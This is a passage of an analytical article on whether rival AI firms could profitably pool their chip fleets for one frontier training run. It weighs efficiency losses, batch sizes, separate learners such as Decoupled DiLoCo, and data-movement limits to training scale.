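The largest fleet would also have failures if it trained alone, so only the extra losses count against a merger. Suppose the pool has a million chips, half of them in the largest fleet. Mixing chip types leaves 90 percent of the speed, and the long links leave 95 percent of that. Goodput falls from about 94 to 88 percent, if chips fail as often as in Llama 3's run and *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* simulates elastic lockstep training correctly. The firms also double the batch, from a fifth to two fifths of the critical batch size. By Bergsma and colleagues' formula, the run then needs 1.4 times the minimum number of tokens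 instead of 1.2 times, which makes training 86 percent as efficient. Together, these losses leave 69 percent of the pooled compute.

Batch size affects this estimate most. If the largest fleet already trained at the critical batch size, doubling the batch would leave the pool with only 53 percent. The firms could keep the old batch size, but each chip would have half as much work between exchanges.

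Separate learners would avoid most of the losses from links, mixed chips and failures, but would learn less efficiently. In the experiments on small models, four learners needed about 10 percent more compute than one, and eight needed 35 percent more, which is equivalent to using 91 or 74 percent of the compute. Both figures are better than 69 percent, but nobody has published how much extra compute a frontier model would need.

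### When merging pays

Suppose three fleets deliver 5, 3 and 2 units of useful training per month when each trains alone. The largest would need six months to complete a 30-unit run. Together, the fleets would deliver 10 units per month at perfect efficiency, so pooling them is faster than using the largest alone only if efficiency exceeds 50 percent. At 80 percent, the pool delivers 8 units per month and finishes in 3.75 months. If integrating the fleets delays the start by more than 2.25 months, the pool finishes later than the largest fleet would have alone.

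In general, if a run would take the largest fleet *T* months alone, that fleet has a share *s* of the combined output, and the pool's efficiency is *e*, then

*longest worthwhile delay = T × (1 − s ÷ e)*

The table shows how many months the pool needs to complete a run that would take its largest fleet six months on its own. The figures in brackets are the longest worthwhile delays.

| Fleet sizes | 60% efficiency | 70% | 80% | 90% |
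|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3 and 3 | 4.0 (2.0) | 3.4 (2.6) | 3.0 (3.0) | 2.7 (3.3) |
| 5, 3 and 2 | 5.0 (1.0) | 4.3 (1.7) | 3.75 (2.25) | 3.3 (2.7) |
| 8, 1 and 1 | 8.0 (none) | 6.9 (none) | 6.0 (none) | 5.3 (0.7) |

A firm with 80 percent of the chips would gain almost nothing from pooling them, whereas firms of similar size can gain even if the pool is inefficient. Longer runs can absorb longer delays. But according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, runs rarely last more than six months, because the hardware and software may become obsolete in the meantime.

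Integration would probably take several months even for a pool of Nvidia GPUs, longer than most of the delays in the table. But the largest fleet can start alone. If the others join after three months, 15 units remain, and the pool finishes them in another 1.9 months, so the whole run takes 4.9 months instead of six.

Google tested late joining with a model of 2 billion parameters. Extra chips were available for half of each run's arithmetic. Doubling the compute cut Decoupled DiLoCo's training time to 75 percent of what it was without extra chips, but lengthened lockstep training by 2 percent. Lockstep training got faster only when the extra chips quadrupled the compute, taking 80 percent of its original time, compared with 62 percent for Decoupled DiLoCo.

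Decoupled DiLoCo's times match the theoretical optimum almost exactly, so either the overhead was negligible or Google left it out of the calculation. The lockstep runs had to copy the model to the new chips and send gradients over links with no reserved bandwidth. Firms that had planned the merger and installed fibre would lose much less.

### When to leave out the slowest fleet

If the software gave every fleet an equal share of the work, the three invented fleets would together deliver 6 units per month, no more than the two larger ones alone.

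Even if the work is divided well, a third fleet can make the other two less efficient, for example because it needs different software or fails more often. Suppose the two larger fleets run at 90 percent efficiency and deliver 7.2 units per month. Adding the third helps only if the whole pool stays above 72 percent efficiency. At 70 percent, all three together would deliver 7 units per month, less than the two larger fleets deliver alone.

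Waiting for the third fleet is rarely worthwhile either. If it brings the pool to 8 units per month, the run takes 3.75 months instead of 4.2, so a two-week wait would cancel the gain. The fleet's 2 units of computing power would add only 0.8 units to the run. It could contribute more by generating attempts for reinforcement learning or writing synthetic data, where it would lose much less of its output.

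At 80 percent efficiency, merging all three fleets adds 3 units per month to what the largest could do alone, but the two smaller fleets lose 5 units of their own work.

### Why more chips eventually stop helping

Some of the time in a training step does not shrink when more chips share the work. Suppose a step takes 5 seconds, including 0.25 seconds of delay that cannot overlap with other work. With twice as many chips and the same batch, the step takes 2.6 seconds, so training is 1.9 times as fast. With 16 times as many chips, it is only about nine times as fast, and no number of chips could make it more than 20 times as fast.

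A larger batch gives each chip more to do, but only up to the critical batch size. Communication can also grow with the number of chips. In *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024), Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on up to 2,048 H100s with fully sharded data parallelism. They kept the work per GPU constant, so the batch grew with the cluster. Between 128 and 2,048 GPUs, the speed per GPU fell by 37 percent, so 16 times as many GPUs trained only ten times as fast. Each GPU still drew 94 percent as much power, so every token took about 50 percent more energy.

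The losses were larger with a fixed batch size. When Fernandez and colleagues went from 16 to 256 GPUs, utilization fell from 40 percent to less than 15 percent, so training ran less than six times as fast on 16 times as many GPUs.

These results are too pessimistic for frontier models, where each GPU does much more arithmetic between exchanges. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports about 80 percent of the ideal speed-up for a 70-billion-parameter model on 4,096 GPUs of a Swiss supercomputer. Communication was the main bottleneck there too, and the engineers reduced it partly by combining many small gradient exchanges into fewer large ones.

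Newer chips make the problem harder, because a chip that computes faster leaves less time to exchange the same data during computation. *Simulating LLM training workloads for heterogeneous compute and network infrastructure* (Kumar, Temura and colleagues, 2025) cites a trend in which chip speed triples while the bandwidth between chips grows 1.4-fold.

### A 2024 estimate of the limit

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, estimated how large a run could get before moving data took up too much time. Their simulator searches all the ways of dividing a model among GPUs and picks the fastest. They assumed that:

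- the run lasts three months and uses about 20 tokens per parameter
- the batch grows with the sixth root of training compute, so a run 64 times larger uses batches twice the size
- deeper models come with size, at roughly the same rate as larger batches
- GPUs never fail, and all servers share one fast network

By one estimate, training on H100s in servers of eight stays efficient up to 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, which was several hundred times the largest run at the time. Training counts as efficient here if utilization is at least 80 percent of what a single GPU can sustain.

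| Network between H100s | Limit for dense models | Limit for mixture-of-experts models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network between servers | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP | 7 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP |
| A tenth of the delay | 1 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 7 × 10<sup>28</sup> |
| NVLink between all GPUs | 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 7 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
| NVLink and a tenth of the delay | 5 × 10<sup>31</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>32</sup> |

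Runs can exceed this limit, but they waste more of the hardware. While bandwidth is the bottleneck, doubling the number of GPUs still makes training roughly 60 to 70 percent faster. Once delay is the bottleneck, extra GPUs do not speed up training.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put that absolute limit at about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP. In Epoch AI's derivation, a model with 400 trillion parameters needs 8,000 trillion tokens. Batches of 4 million tokens make that 2 billion steps, leaving about 4 milliseconds for each. A model with 120 layers needs at least 480 matrix multiplications in a row per step. If each takes 9 microseconds, including the delay between GPUs, together they take up all 4 milliseconds.

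By the usual estimate, a million B200s running for 100 days at 40 percent of their peak speed would do about 8 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP of training. That is less than half the efficient limit, so data movement inside the sites should not prevent a million-chip run, even under this fairly pessimistic model.

Distance lowers the limit, because signals take 24 milliseconds to travel around a ring like the one in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt scenario. If that delay can take up at most 5 percent of a training step, each step must last at least 0.48 seconds. With the same batch of 4 million tokens, the largest three-month run would be 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, far less than a million chips could do. But this limit grows with the square of the batch size, so batches of 63 million tokens, the largest DeepSeek-V3 used, would raise it to 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP.

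### How later work changed the estimate

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph recognised that their result depended heavily on how fast batches could grow. Using a much faster rate proposed by DeepSeek raised the efficient limit to 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP, which they considered rather optimistic. Zhang and colleagues published their law for the critical batch size just before Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model came out. According to Epoch AI, that law raises the limit from 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> to about 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP.

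The 2024 estimate tied the critical batch size to the model's performance, whereas Bergsma and colleagues tied it to the amount of training data. A firm that wants to finish sooner could therefore train a smaller model on more data, which allows larger batches and so uses more chips. In one comparison with large batches, a model with 266 million parameters and 80 tokens per parameter was a better use of time and compute than one with 610 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. This approach has a limit because a smaller model offers fewer ways to split its matrices among chips.

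Better optimizers have also weakened one of the model's assumptions. In 2024, it was unclear whether frontier runs could ever practically use optimizers that take more account of the shape of the loss than Adam does. Khona and colleagues have since used two of them, Muon and SOAP, to reach batches 25 times the 4 million tokens in the latency calculation. An increase of that size would raise the limits about 600-fold under Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified formula, if nothing else changed.

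But the evidence for such batches comes from small runs. The largest models in Khona and colleagues' benchmark comparison took about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP to train, roughly 16,000 times less than the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Their 72-billion-parameter model reached a lower loss with Muon and twice the usual batch than with AdamW. It scored higher on coding (63.5 against 59.0) but lower on mathematics (80.8 against 84.0). *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) also reports lower losses with Muon, but warns that the bends in curves that researchers often use to find the critical batch size can be misleading.

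Nvidia's fastest links also now join 72 GPUs, up from eight. So the original limit of 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP is probably too low, perhaps by a factor of 100, though nobody has come close enough to test it.

### Would anyone choose to train this way?

Epoch AI concluded that training across many sites is feasible, but that companies would prefer single large campuses if they could get them. Using many sites adds links that can fail and complicates saving the model and scheduling work. A large campus can also run any method designed for distant sites, plus methods that need very fast links everywhere, which distant sites can't run. Epoch AI expects companies to spread out only when they can't get enough power in one place, probably above 10 gigawatts.

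Companies' choices since then fit this view. OpenAI used one site for GPT-6 Astra, and Cursor and SpaceXAI are using one site for their next model. Power supply will eventually favour spreading training across sites, partly because utilities hesitate to build for one enormous customer that might default. Epoch AI's earlier *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that the largest run by 2030 would be 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP on a single campus and 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> on a national network, almost seven times as much.

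But these arguments concern companies deciding where to build. Rival firms considering a merger already have their campuses, and they could instead train separately until one of them has a larger campus. The compute used to train frontier models grew four- to fivefold per year between 2010 and 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the largest hypothetical fleet would need about four months to grow from 5 to 8 units. A merger at 80 percent efficiency would therefore put the firms about four months ahead. That lead is valuable in a race or an emergency, but the merger is hard to justify if integration takes just as long.

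In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Google's researchers argue that lockstep training sacrifices too much by requiring every chip to have the same parameters at all times. They expect methods that keep running through failures to go "from advantageous to necessary" as training spreads to distant sites with limited bandwidth and unreliable hardware.

Their own simulations suggest that "necessary" is too strong for a million chips. At the failure rates of recent large clusters, four learners would get 9 to 16 percent more useful chip time than elastic lockstep training, a gain not much larger than the extra compute they need. With eight learners, the gain would exceed the extra compute only in a run on roughly two to three and a half million chips, or fewer if larger models need proportionally less extra compute. Leading firms can also afford enough fibre to remove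 the bandwidth limit.

Rival firms have another reason to prefer separate learners. A firm might withdraw its chips for its own work or join months after the others. In lockstep training, each such change means dividing the work again, and losing half the chips would halve the batch or double the length of every step. With separate learners, the remaining firms can keep training, so the firms might accept some loss of learning efficiency even if their chips rarely failed.
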